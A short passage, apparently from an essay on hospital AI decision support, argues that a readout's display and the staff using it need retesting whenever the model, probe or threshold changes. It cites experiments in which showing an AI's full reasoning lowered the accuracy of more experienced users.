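The hospital should retest the readout whenever the vendor changes the model, the probe or the threshold, and it should retest the staff too. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, people had become better at checking facts unaided. The quotations that had helped them before no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy. A display that helps new pharmacists could therefore make them less accurate a year later, even if the probe's error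 rates haven't changed.
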